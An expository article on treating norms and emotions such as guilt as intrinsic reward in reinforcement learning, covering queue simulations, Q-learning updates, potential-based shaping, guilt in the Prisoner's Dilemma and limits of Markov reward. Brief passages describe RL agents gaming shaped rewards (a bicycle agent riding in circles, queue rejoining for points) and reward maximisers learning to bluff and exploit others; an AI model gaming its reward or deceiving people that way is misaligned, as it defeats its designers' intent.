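# Norms and emotions as intrinsic reward in reinforcement learning: what agents can and cannot learn this way

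## Background: reward, norms, emotions and the claim that joins them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward over time. The reward is a number that usually measures success at a task, such as points in a game or cans a robot has collected. Some researchers add another number, which the agent computes for itself. It goes up when the agent follows a social norm and down when the agent breaks one, and the researchers describe the decrease as guilt or shame. How much of a norm or an emotion an agent can acquire this way is an open question.

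A simple example is the simulated shop queue in *Noe* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2021), which studies how emotional responses affect norms in a society of agents. Tzeng's doctoral dissertation, *Understanding the Interplay of Social Signals and Values in Norm Emergence* (2023), gives the details. The agents need food, but the shop serves only eight at a time, so the rest line up outside. An agent in the line gains 1 point of internal reward if it waits. If it pushes in, it eats sooner but loses 1 point, and the agents who see it display a negative emotion, which Tzeng reads as anger or disdain. The shop doesn't fine or ban agents that push in. The only other entry in the payoff table is a loss of 500 points for starving to death.

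### The learning loop

At each step an agent observes a state (its place in the line, say, and how hungry it is), takes an action, and receives a reward and a new state. Its policy is the rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities of actions. The aim of learning is a policy with a high return, where the return is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

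The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards, and Q(s, a) is the expected return of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards.

Q-learning is a standard way to estimate these numbers from experience, and Tzeng's later agents use it. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. After every step it corrects one entry, by a rule that the textbook chapter *Learning to Act* writes as:

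Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state. The term in brackets is the error in the old estimate, and the learning rate α sets how much of it the agent corrects in each update.

The queue example can be worked through with this formula, using invented figures for everything but the guilt. Pushing in currently has an estimate of 3.0 and waiting has 2.0, so the agent pushes in. Early food brings 2 points from the environment and guilt takes away 1, so r = 1. The best estimate in the new state is 1.0, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. The bracket is then 1 + 0.9 − 3.0 = −1.1, and the estimate for pushing in drops from 3.0 to 2.89, which is still high enough for the agent to push in. If the same thing keeps happening and the other estimates don't change, the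 estimate for pushing in falls towards 1.9. After 23 updates it is below 2.0, and the agent prefers to wait. Without the guilt, it would have settled at 2.9 and the agent would have kept pushing in. If early food had brought 4 points, the estimate would have settled at 3.9 even with the guilt, and the penalty would not have changed the agent's choice.

The agent discovers the penalty only by pushing in, so a plain Q-learner has to break the norm to learn it, unless somebody warns it first or it can learn by watching others. The update formula also receives only one number, the 2 points for food minus the 1 point for guilt. The update would be the same if the agent felt no guilt and the shop charged a 1-point fee instead.

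Whether guilt counts as an intrinsic reward depends on how strictly the term is used. Moerland and colleagues (2017) use it strictly in their survey, *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*. They define intrinsic reward as reward that derives from the agent's own history and its model of the world, does not depend on external resources, and is independent of any particular domain. Curiosity is their example. A fixed penalty for jumping a queue would probably not qualify, because it is specific to queues. Tzeng uses the term more loosely, for rewards that come from an agent's internal state rather than physical rewards from the environment. She draws the line slightly differently between studies. In her pandemic simulation, she classes the satisfaction of reaching a goal as intrinsic reward and other agents' reactions to a violation as extrinsic. Most work on norms needs the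 looser sense, in which intrinsic reward is whatever the agent computes from its own state or judgement and adds to the extrinsic reward. Penalties that others impose are extrinsic.

### Several agents and conflicting interests

Norms require more than one agent. The standard model for several learners is the Markov game, which *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) credits to Littman (1994). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a reward function for each agent, transition probabilities that depend on all the agents' actions, and a distribution over starting states. Each agent's return depends on the other agents' policies as well as its own.

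In some of these games, the agents' interests conflict with the group's. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) defines social dilemmas using four payoffs. Two players who cooperate get R each, and two who defect get P each. When only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if players have a motive to defect. That motive can be greed (T > R, so defecting against a cooperator yields more than cooperating), fear (P > S, so defecting against a defector yields more than cooperating) or both. In the paper's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, R is 3, P is 1, T is 4 and S is 0, so players have both motives.

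Subtracting 1 point of guilt from every defection lowers T to 3 and P to 0. Greed and fear both fall to zero, and the player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Slightly more guilt makes cooperation the better reply to either move, while slightly less leaves the dilemma intact. Whether guilt makes cooperation the better choice in a game like this depends on its size relative to the temptation to defect, and the designer sets both.

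Real queues unfold over time, and Leibo and colleagues extended the test to games that do too. In these games, cooperation and defection are properties of whole policies, usually a matter of degree, and the same inequalities apply to the policies' long-run returns. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. Either can fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival for a while. Hitting the rival earns no points, but the agents still learned to fire often when apples were scarce and less when they were plentiful. Behaviour that an onlooker would call aggression therefore came from a reward for collecting apples alone, which is a reason for care when inferring an agent's motives from its behaviour.

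That work dates from 2017 and used small neural networks, but the framework is still in use. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) divides sequential dilemmas into two families. In a public goods dilemma, an individual gives something up to provide a benefit that everybody shares, so individuals are tempted to free ride. In a commons dilemma, individuals use up a shared resource. An infected agent that stays at home to protect others faces something like a public goods dilemma.

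For a single agent in a stable environment, Q-learning's estimates provably converge to the correct values under some conditions on learning rate and exploration. This guarantee is lost when several agents learn at once, because each agent's environment includes the others, whose behavior keeps changing. An agent that learned to wait when the others were patient may later find that they no longer are.

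### Three definitions of a norm

Researchers in this area use the word "norm" for at least three things.

The least demanding definition of a norm is a regularity of behaviour. A norm has emerged once a set share of a population does the same thing in the same situation, and Tzeng, like others before her, sets the share at 90%. The main appeal of this definition is that it is easy to measure, but it also covers behaviour that few people would call a norm, such as carrying an umbrella in the rain. In one of Tzeng's simulated pandemic societies, more than 90% of agents came to get vaccinated because they had learned that it maximised their payoff. Tzeng counts this as an emerged norm, although nobody had imposed any expectation about vaccination.

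A richer definition includes the attitudes of the group, whose members judge acts acceptable or unacceptable and react accordingly. *Classifying Sanctions and Designing a Conceptual Sanctioning Process Model* (Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues, 2016) describes norms as the standards of correct behaviour that each party expects from the others. A sanction is then a positive or negative reaction to someone keeping or breaking the standard. On this definition, a norm can exist even when many people break it, provided that the others disapprove.

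Reactions differ in how much the receiver has to infer from them. In Tzeng's running example, Becka sits in a café with symptoms of Covid-19. Alice reports her, and Becka has to go into quarantine. Charlie only tells her that people who roam about with symptoms end up in quarantine. David turns cold towards her, and Becka has to work out why. She may get it wrong, since his coldness may have nothing to do with her. Tzeng calls Alice's reaction a sanction, Charlie's a "tell" and David's a "hint". All three carry normative information, meaning any signal about what others approve or disapprove of.

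The third definition treats a norm as an explicit rule in a formal language. Singh (2012), in *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, gives it five slots: a subject whom the norm binds or entitles, an object with respect to whom it does so, an organisational context, an antecedent that brings the norm into force, and a consequent. What counts as a violation depends on the type of norm. Someone violates a prohibition by bringing about the consequent while the antecedent holds. Someone violates an authorisation by bringing about the consequent while the antecedent is false, like a colleague who uses a borrowed instrument outside the agreed hours. Singh also defines commitments, sanctions and powers in the same form. Tzeng drops the context and keeps the other four slots, so that the queue rule becomes

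Prohibition(Bob, Caleb, lining up at the grocery store, jumping the queue)

where Caleb manages the store. The attraction for a programmer is obvious: a machine can check whether Bob has broken this. But somebody has to write the rule down first. In both the queue and the pandemic simulation Tzeng supplies the rule whose violation triggers the penalty, so the agents there can learn to follow it but have no need to discover it.

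### Emotions as appraisals

Many psychologists hold that an emotion arises from an appraisal, in which a person evaluates an event against their goals and standards. So the same event can produce different emotions in different people. A man who pushes into a queue may frighten one bystander and amuse another.

Programmers favour the version of this view that Ortony, Clore and Collins published in *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (1988), known as the OCC model. It sorts emotions by what the person is evaluating. People are pleased or displeased by events, depending on their goals, and so feel joy or distress. They approve or disapprove of actions, their own or other people's, depending on their standards, and so feel pride, shame, admiration or reproach. They find objects appealing or repellent, and so like or dislike them. In this model, some emotions combine two of these evaluations,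 as anger does when someone disapproves of what somebody did and is displeased by the result.

Norms enter through the standards. Guilt and shame are both about oneself, but guilt is commonly said to concern an act ("I did a bad thing") and to tend to lead to apology and repair, and shame to concern the whole person, often as others see them, and to tend to lead to hiding. Anger at a violation is directed at others and tends to lead to confrontation. Emotions can also trigger one another. Tzeng cites a 2006 model by von Scheve and colleagues in which an observer's contempt or disgust at a transgression acts as a sanction that produces shame, guilt or embarrassment in the transgressor, and fear of going through this deters others from breaking the norm.

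For the queue, Tzeng adopts OCC but keeps only two of its dimensions, valence (positive or negative) and intensity. Each emotion is a whole number with a duration, and it fades by 1 point a step. The agents appraise only whether somebody kept or broke the queueing norm. They can tell a reaction to their own act from a reaction to another's act, but they cannot tell guilt from shame. Tzeng leaves separating emotions to future work. She also assumes that agents always display what they feel and always read each other correctly, which rules out the misunderstanding between Becka and David.

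### Tzeng's claim

The statement that ties these strands together comes from a three-page abstract for the doctoral consortium of a 2022 conference on multiagent systems. In it Tzeng (2022), in *Engineering Normative and Cognitive Agents with Emotions and Values*, proposed an agent architecture with norms, emotions and values, and asked four questions:

- How do agents' emotional responses to the outcomes of their interactions affect the emergence of norms and social welfare?
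- How does reinforcement learning accommodate reasoning about cognitive constructs, emotions and norms?
- How does indirect information, such as an expressed emotion, influence the emergence of norms?
- How does social value orientation, the weight that an agent gives to others' outcomes relative to its own, influence the robustness of norms?

The queue simulation addresses the first question. Reinforcement learning first appears in the pandemic simulation, which Tzeng used for the two middle questions. She treated normative information as a reward that comes from the agent's beliefs and added it to the reward from the environment, using an existing method called belief reward shaping.

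In the introduction, she wrote that reinforcement learning "has the potential to model norms and emotions" if one treats normative information as an intrinsic reward. Later, among the findings of the pandemic study, she made the stronger claim that it "can model norms and emotions". The abstract gives no figures for either claim, which is normal for a student's progress report, and it would be unfair to judge it as a full paper. The dissertation that followed does have figures, and it keeps the Q-learning agents, but its research questions no longer include how reinforcement learning accommodates norms and emotions. The measures it lists for the pandemic study cover infections, deaths, vaccination, isolation and goals, but not emotion.

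The careful wording is the better one to test, but the verb "model" is ambiguous. To "model" an emotion can mean that a researcher can write something down in the formalism and label it guilt. That claim is true but nearly trivial, because a program can attach a number to any event it can detect. To "model" an emotion can also mean that the agent learns something that works as guilt does, which would be a substantial result.

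### What would count as learning a norm or an emotion

It helps to split both halves of the claim into separate achievements, with the evidence that each would need.

| What the agent would have | In the queue | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| A norm, as compliance | It stops pushing in | Violations fall over the course of learning |
| A norm, as a standard it applies | It also waits at a bus stop it has never met, and when nobody is looking | Behaviour in new situations and without observers |
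| A norm, as a basis for judging others | It objects when another agent pushes in | Reactions to others that the designer did not script |
| An emotion, as a signal with a sign | A number drops after it pushes in, and its later choices change | The behaviour changes when the designer removes the number |
| An emotion, as one of several distinct states | After guilt it gives the place back; after shame it leaves; in anger it confronts somebody | Different causes lead to different later behaviour |

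Compliance is the weakest of these, and a large enough external fine would also produce it. Applying the norm in new cases is harder. The test without observers is, on its own, weaker evidence of internalisation than it seems. An agent with a built-in penalty for pushing in will wait its turn even when no one is watching, because the penalty does not depend on being seen. Psychologists would say that a person who behaved this way had internalised the norm, meaning that she had come to keep it without expecting any sanction. The agent, however, had the penalty from the start because its designer put it there. Its good conduct when unobserved would be a sign of internalisation only if it had acquired the penalty itself, for instance from other agents' reactions.

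The same caution applies to judging others. Tzeng's queue agents react to those who push in, but this reaction is hard-coded.

Swapping emotion labels is a quick way to check whether they refer to distinct states in the agent. In the queue example, every update stays the same if the 1-point penalty is called "shame" or "regret" instead of "guilt", or is given no name at all. In a system with distinct emotional states, guilt would have effects that shame did not, so the labels could not be swapped so easily.

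## Mathematical results: what adding a norm reward changes

Adding a reward for keeping a norm can change how quickly a learning agent finds the policy that was already best for it, or it can make a different policy the best one. A theorem from 1999 describes a form of added reward that can have only the first effect, but the guilt reward in Tzeng's queue does not have that form.

### Why designers add internal reward

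The obvious way to build an agent is to reward it for what its designer wants and for nothing else. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, questioned this by asking how animals come by their rewards. (This is Satinder Singh, not the Singh who defined norms as rules with slots.) Natural selection favours animals that leave many descendants, but an animal gets no jolt of pleasure for each grandchild. It gets hunger, thirst and curiosity instead. The framework therefore keeps two quantities apart. A fitness function F scores the agent's whole history h, and a reward function r drives its learning. The optimal reward function is the one that produces the highest expected fitness over a range of environments:

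r* = arg max E[F(h)], where the maximum is over reward functions r and h is the history of an agent that learns from r

This definition doesn't require r to resemble F. In a simulation by Singh, Lewis and Barto, an agent in a 6 × 6 grid gains a point of fitness for every step on which it isn't hungry. Drinking earns no fitness, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.01 per step if it wasn't thirsty and −0.05 if it was. This amounts to a thirst penalty of 0.04, although thirst isn't part of the fitness score. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal, because some reward functions made drinking so attractive that the agent ate too little.

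An agent with a long enough life could learn that water leads to food. The extra reward helps because real agents have short lives, poor memories and limited foresight. Singh, Lewis and colleagues give a more extreme case in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent looked for worms at the ends of three corridors. It couldn't see a worm until it was standing on one, and it didn't remember where it had already looked. When eating was the only source of reward, the agent got stuck and ate about 1 worm in 10,000 steps. An agent that moved at random ate about 60. With the best reward function, which gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing something the agent hadn't done recently, the agent ate about 409.

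In one experiment in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) let the agent see the worm but varied how many steps ahead it could plan. The added reward helped at intermediate depths. Once the agent could plan 8 steps ahead, enough to reach the worm from anywhere, no internal reward could beat a plain reward for eating. They conjecture that, in general, an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from its designer's goal.

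This is a good argument for curiosity bonuses, but it supports guilt less directly. Pushing into a queue may be the best policy by the agent's own reward, in which case a cleverer agent might do it too. The designer objects because the designer cares about everybody in the queue.

In *Emerging Social Awareness*, Sequeira, Melo and colleagues applied the framework to that second problem by choosing rewards according to the fitness of a whole population. In one of their scenarios, two agents compete for one food source. The agent that ate last restarts closer to the food, so it can keep eating while the other starves. That agent can receive +1 for holding back and −1 for eating again. One such reward applies only when the other agent is there trying to eat. Another applies whether or not the other agent is present, and Sequeira and colleagues compare it to acting by one's own standards. They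 searched for the weights on these rewards that maximised the population's fitness, and report that agents learned to give up some of their own welfare to benefit the population. Better planning would not obviously make these rewards redundant, since a selfish agent that planned perfectly could still have reason to take the food.

### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Extra reward can easily teach an agent unintended behaviour. In a 1998 study, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for getting closer but did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. An agent that earns a point each time it joins a queue could similarly collect points by repeatedly leaving and rejoining.

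Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that rules this out. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the discounted change in potential on top of its ordinary reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the agent's own discount rate. To see why this is safe, add up the extra reward along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

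[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The agent gains γΦ(s₁) on reaching s₁ and, after discounting, loses the same amount on leaving it. The same happens at every later state, so the sum telescopes to −Φ(s₀). If the task ends, this requires the final state to have zero potential. The agent's actions don't affect the starting state, so every policy's total discounted reward changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

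One example is a queue with three states: Back, Front and Fed, which ends the episode. Eating gives a reward of 5, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. An agent at the back can push in and eat at once, for a return of 5. Or it can wait, move to the front and eat one step later, for a return of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Pushing in is better by 0.5.

Now suppose that the designer tries to encourage waiting with potentials of 2 for Back, 10 for Front and 0 for Fed.

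| Path | Extra reward at each step | Discounted total | Return with food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push in | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | −2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Wait, then eat | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, then 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 7 − 9 = −2 | 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 |

The agent gets a 7-point bonus for waiting, which is more than the food is worth. It still does better by pushing in, because it loses the bonus when it leaves the front of the queue.

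A much smaller guilt penalty of 1 point for pushing in makes waiting the better choice, because pushing in then returns 4 and waiting returns 4.5. No choice of potentials could produce this penalty. Fed has a potential of zero, so if the two steps of the patient path carry no extra reward, Front must also have a potential of zero, and therefore so must Back. The extra reward for pushing in is then zero too.

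Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. For any extra reward that isn't potential-based, there is some environment in which it makes the wrong policy optimal. A designer who doesn't know the environment therefore can't guarantee that such a reward will preserve the optimal policy, though in some environments it may. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by characterising all the reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies. Doubling every reward is one such change. Another is adding a penalty for something the agent was never going to do, such as guilt about an act that isn't worthwhile anyway.

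A potential can look a lot like guilt. If the state records whether the agent has ever broken the norm, the potential could be 10 for a clean record and 0 for a spoiled one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first violation then brings an immediate reward of 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. But an agent that keeps its record clean receives 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 on every step, which over an endless future adds up to a discounted total of −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. Because this total is the same as the penalty for one violation, this guilt gives the agent no lasting reason to obey the norm.

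A potential does affect the estimates the agent effectively starts with. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no extra reward but starts with the potentials as its initial estimates. Given the same experiences, the two also choose actions with the same probabilities, if they choose by comparing the estimates within a state. In the example, the learner without the extra reward would start with an over-optimistic estimate of 10 for being at the front. If it happens to wait first and never experiments, it may go on waiting because it never finds out how much pushing in would bring. It would then comply with the norm out of ignorance, and continued exploration would correct the error.

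### Advice about actions and beliefs about consequences

Norms usually concern actions, whereas Φ(s) scores only states. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the method to pairs of a state and an action. Their look-ahead advice has the form

F(s, a, s′, a′) = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the action that the agent takes next. Because the potential now differs between actions in the same state, the learned values no longer rank the actions correctly by themselves. The agent has to add the potential back and choose the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a).

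Suppose that pushing in has a potential of −1 and every other action has 0. Before it has learned anything, the agent compares −1 with 0 and waits. Whenever it pushes in, the formula adds 0 − (−1) = +1 to its reward, so its estimate for pushing in rises towards 6 instead of 5. With the potential added back, 6 − 1 = 5 is still more than 4.5, so the agent learns to push in. The advice discourages pushing in at the start, and the extra reward then exactly cancels that effect. A designer who used the −1 as an ordinary penalty, without the +1, would have changed the best policy.

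Tzeng's abstract cites the method in *Belief Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Marom and Rosman, 2018). This method gives the agent prior beliefs about the rewards it will receive, and these beliefs lose influence as the agent gains experience. Under suitable conditions, Q-learning then still reaches the optimal policy of the original task.

In a simple version of the idea, the agent's prior belief is a prediction of reward that it averages with the rewards it observes, so experience can refute the belief. If the agent starts out believing that pushing in brings −2, with the weight of 20 observations, but pushing in actually brings +2 every time, its estimate of the reward is −2 at first, 0 after 20 violations and 1.6 after 180.

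That means belief shaping suits some normative information. Charlie's warning to Becka about quarantine is a prediction, and she would be right to drop it if nobody ever went into quarantine. Belief shaping suits guilt less well, because people who have internalised a norm don't usually stop feeling guilty when they discover that nobody punishes violations. So the cited theorem protects Tzeng's agents from being misled only if the normative reward fades, but a lasting norm needs a reward that stays. Whether the reward fades in her pandemic simulation depends on its shaping formula.

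### Several learners

With several agents there is no single best policy. The usual substitute is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) proves that potential-based rewards leave the Nash equilibria of a game unchanged, however many of the agents receive them. The proof uses the same telescoping sum. If the other agents' policies are fixed, the return of each of the remaining agent's policies shifts by −Φ(s₀), so its best reply stays the same.

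Most games have more than one equilibrium, however, and potentials can influence which one the agents reach. They change what an agent tries early on, which changes what the others experience. Devlin and Kudenko showed this with a small coordination game. The first agent chooses between a safe route worth 9 and a risky route, where the agents get 10 if they then pick the same action and −10 if they don't. Taking the safe route is an equilibrium, and so is taking the risky route and coordinating on either action, but miscoordinating is not.

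They ran each version 100 times, for 100,000 episodes a run:

- Without extra reward, the agents settled on the best outcome 72% of the time.
- With potentials that favoured coordination, they did so 100% of the time.
- With potentials that favoured miscoordination, they never settled on the best outcome. They took the safe route instead, and never settled on miscoordination either.
- With a plain bonus of 30 for miscoordinating, which isn't potential-based, they learned to miscoordinate. The bonus turned a loss of 10 into a gain of 20.

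The third result is the most informative for norms. Even a badly chosen potential could not establish behaviour that the game made unprofitable, although it did leave the agents with the worse of two stable outcomes. The theorem does not depend on the size of the game, but the experiment involves only two agents and six states, so its percentages are weak evidence about larger games.

The original proofs assume that the potential of a state never changes. That would exclude most emotions, since feelings wear off, as they do in Tzeng's queue. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) shows that the guarantees still hold if the potential depends on time as well as state, so that F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t), where t and t′ are the times at which the agent enters the two states. When the agent leaves a state, the potential subtracted must be the value the state had when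 the agent arrived. A passing mood can meet this condition, but it then affects the equilibria no more than a fixed potential does.

### Guilt in a Prisoner's Dilemma

In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players move once and the game ends. Two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator it exploits gets 0. Defecting therefore yields 2 more than cooperating against a cooperator, and 1 more against a defector. A reward based on the potential of the state would add the same constant to all four payoffs, so it could not affect the choice.

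Let g be the amount of guilt, subtracted from a defector's payoff. Much depends on what triggers it. Guilt might follow only the betrayal of someone who cooperated, or it might follow every defection. If both players feel it in the same way, the equilibria without random moves are:

| Guilt | Only after defecting against a cooperator | After every defection |
|---|---|---|
| g below 1 | Both defect | Both defect |
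| g between 1 and 2 | Both defect | One cooperates and the other defects |
| g above 2 | Both cooperate, or both defect | Both cooperate |

When players feel guilt about every defection, g above 2 makes cooperation dominant (the better reply to either move), as guilt above 1 did in the earlier example. In the middle row, for example at g = 1.5, a player who expects defection prefers to cooperate, for 0 instead of −0.5, but one who expects cooperation prefers to defect, for 3.5 instead of 3. A moderate amount of guilt in both players can therefore produce a stable outcome in which one exploits the other.

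Guilt about betrayal alone never removes mutual defection, however large g is, because a player who defects against a defector feels none. What it does is create a second equilibrium. Suppose the other player cooperates with probability p. Cooperating then yields 3p on average, while defecting yields (5 − g)p + (1 − p). Cooperating is better when

p > 1/(g − 1)

At g = 3 a player needs to expect cooperation more than half the time, and at g = 11 more than a tenth of the time. Guilt creates the cooperative equilibrium, and adding look-ahead advice that favours cooperating could help learners reach it. Inequity aversion, a dislike of earning more or less than others, also changes the payoffs and can change the equilibria.

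Guilt may be unnecessary if the same two players meet repeatedly and remember what happened. Suppose each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − γ). Defecting now brings 5, then 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good when γ is 0.5 or more, so it is already an equilibrium in that case. A potential-based reward could then guide learners towards it without altering the game. Devlin and Kudenko cite a 2008 study of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman, in which an agent with shaping rewards led an agent without them to a joint policy with a higher average reward.

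The effect of a norm reward depends on the game as well as the reward. A designer who sees more cooperation after adding guilt can't tell from this alone whether guilt made cooperation worthwhile or helped the agents find an equilibrium that already existed. One test is to train agents with guilt, remove it, and let them keep learning and exploring. They would go back to defecting in the one-shot game but might continue to cooperate in the repeated game.

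### When only one side feels guilt

These results assume that both players feel guilt. If only one does, and its guilt subtracts 3 from its reward after every defection, the guiltless player defects. The guilty player then gets 0 for cooperating and 1 − 3 = −2 for defecting, so it keeps cooperating however long it learns. In the original payoffs, it gets 0 and its opponent gets 5.

Guilt that follows only betrayal gives more protection, because a player who feels it can still defect against a known defector without guilt, and both get 1. The protection is weaker when players can't tell whom they are facing. Suppose players meet at random, and 60% have this kind of guilt, with g = 3, while 40% have none. The guilty players can sustain cooperation, since 60% is above the threshold of one half. They then earn 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 on average, while the guiltless players earn 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4.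 If players could choose whether to feel guilt, or if successful types gradually replaced unsuccessful ones, guilt would tend to disappear.

The same problem arises when people can choose whether to use a cooperative agent. Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026), in *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, study households that want to run their appliances at the same cheap hour. If two households use that hour, each pays a congestion cost of 1. If one moves to another time, it pays 1 + p for the inconvenience, with p between 0 and 1, and the other pays nothing. Both would save money in the long run by taking turns, if they value future savings enough.

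Perera and colleagues give the households' software agents an internal bonus for cooperating only when the agent's own cost and the population's cost are both below average. The bonus therefore does not reward an agent for repeatedly giving way at its own expense, as unconditional guilt would. Using evolutionary models and reinforcement learning, they found that households that adopted such agents were not systematically worse off among households that hadn't, and that partial adoption could still lower total costs. For some parameter values, though, households without such agents gained disproportionately from the cooperation the adopters brought about.

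## Mathematical results: which norms a reward function can express

The penalties so far have each been for a single act, such as pushing in or defecting. Many norms are more complicated. They depend on whose turn it is, override one another, allow exceptions, or specify what to do after someone breaks them. The usual kind of reward function cannot express some of these norms, whatever the size of the penalty.

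### Is reward enough?

The most ambitious case for reward comes from Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*. They hypothesise that intelligence, with all the abilities associated with it, serves to maximise an agent's reward in its environment. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them, and bluff other squirrels about where they are. Nobody needs to reward these abilities separately. (An older idea, the reward hypothesis, holds that rewards can represent every goal. Silver and colleagues keep the two apart.)

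They explain social intelligence in the same way. Other agents are part of each agent's environment, and an agent that can anticipate and influence them usually collects more reward. This suggests that guilt may be unnecessary in the queue. If the other customers make enough trouble for anyone who pushes in, an agent that cares only about food will learn to wait.

This explains compliance well but the rest of a norm less well. Silver and colleagues include bluffing and hiding information among the skills that reward can produce, and they count a reward maximiser's ability to exploit other agents' mistakes as an advantage. Such an agent would also learn which customers never complain. Their 2021 evidence came from board games, Atari games and robot grasping, where there were no norms to learn.

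Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that an agent needs several separate rewards. One of their examples is the drive to follow social norms, which competes with other drives such as hunger. A designer can combine such drives into one number by giving each a weight, but a weighted sum rules out some reasonable compromises. Suppose a shop can run its queue in three ways, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and fairness. If the weights add up to 1, the compromise always scores 4, while at least one of the extremes scores 5 or more. No choice of weights selects the compromise, although a manager who didn't want either score to be very low would choose it. Alternating daily between the extremes would average 5 on both scores, but one of them would be 0 every day.

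Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Food is worth more to a hungry animal and water to a thirsty one, so the relative importance of the drives keeps changing. This is weaker evidence against a single-number reward, because such a reward can depend on the agent's condition. The reward in Singh, Lewis and Barto's grid world already varied with hunger and thirst.

Separate rewards are still useful in practice, because an agent with separate estimates for food and norms could show its owner how much of one it had given up for the other. The Q-learner in the queue can't do this because it receives only the total. With separate estimates, the owner could also change the weights without retraining the agent from scratch. The agent would still need a rule for choosing when the estimates conflict.

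Among the critics, Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward can account for knowledge, learning and imitation, but Glukhov (2022) disputes this as well in *Reward is not enough*.

### Tasks that have no reward function

The hypothesis of Silver and colleagues is too broad to prove or refute mathematically, but a narrower question does have a precise answer. A reward is Markov if it depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, and not on anything that happened earlier. Nearly all reinforcement learning uses rewards of this kind. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks such a reward can express. They considered three ways of specifying a task:

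- **A set of acceptable policies.** Every policy in the set must have a higher value than every policy outside it.
- **An ordering of policies.** The designer ranks some or all policies from better to worse, and their values must follow the ranking.
- **An ordering of trajectories.** The designer ranks sequences of states and actions of a fixed length, and their returns must follow the ranking.

Some tasks of each type provably have no suitable Markov reward. The proof uses an environment with two states and two actions, and the example is easy to recast as a norm about taking turns.

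Suppose an agent visits a shop every morning and every afternoon and always meets the same neighbour at the door. Each time, the agent can go first or give way. The norm is that it should go first on exactly one of the two visits, no matter which. The state records only whether it is morning or afternoon. Let x be the extra discounted value of going first rather than giving way in the morning, and y the same quantity for the afternoon.

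| Morning | Afternoon | Value compared with always giving way | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes first | Gives way | x | Yes |
| Gives way | Goes first | y | Yes |
| Goes first | Goes first | x + y | No |
| Gives way | Gives way | 0 | No |

Going first only in the morning must earn more reward than always giving way, so x must be greater than 0. Going first only in the afternoon must earn more reward than always going first, so y must be greater than x + y, and x must therefore be less than 0. Since x cannot be both, no Markov reward expresses the norm.

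The designer could reward only one of the two fair arrangements. If going first gains 1 in the morning and loses 1 in the afternoon, the agent goes first only in the morning, which complies with the norm. But the opposite arrangement, which is equally fair, now scores −1, the lowest of the four possible arrangements. The agent would resist switching even if the neighbour had a good reason to want the mornings.

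Abel and colleagues give another example, in which an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction but may choose any of the four. Many conventions have this form, such as driving on the left or the right, where either works as long as drivers are consistent. A reward can train an agent to keep left, but it can't express that keeping right would have been just as good.

To see how common such tasks are, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the proportion without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. The problem therefore isn't confined to one contrived example. But real norms aren't random sets of policies, so we can infer little about what share of them it affects.
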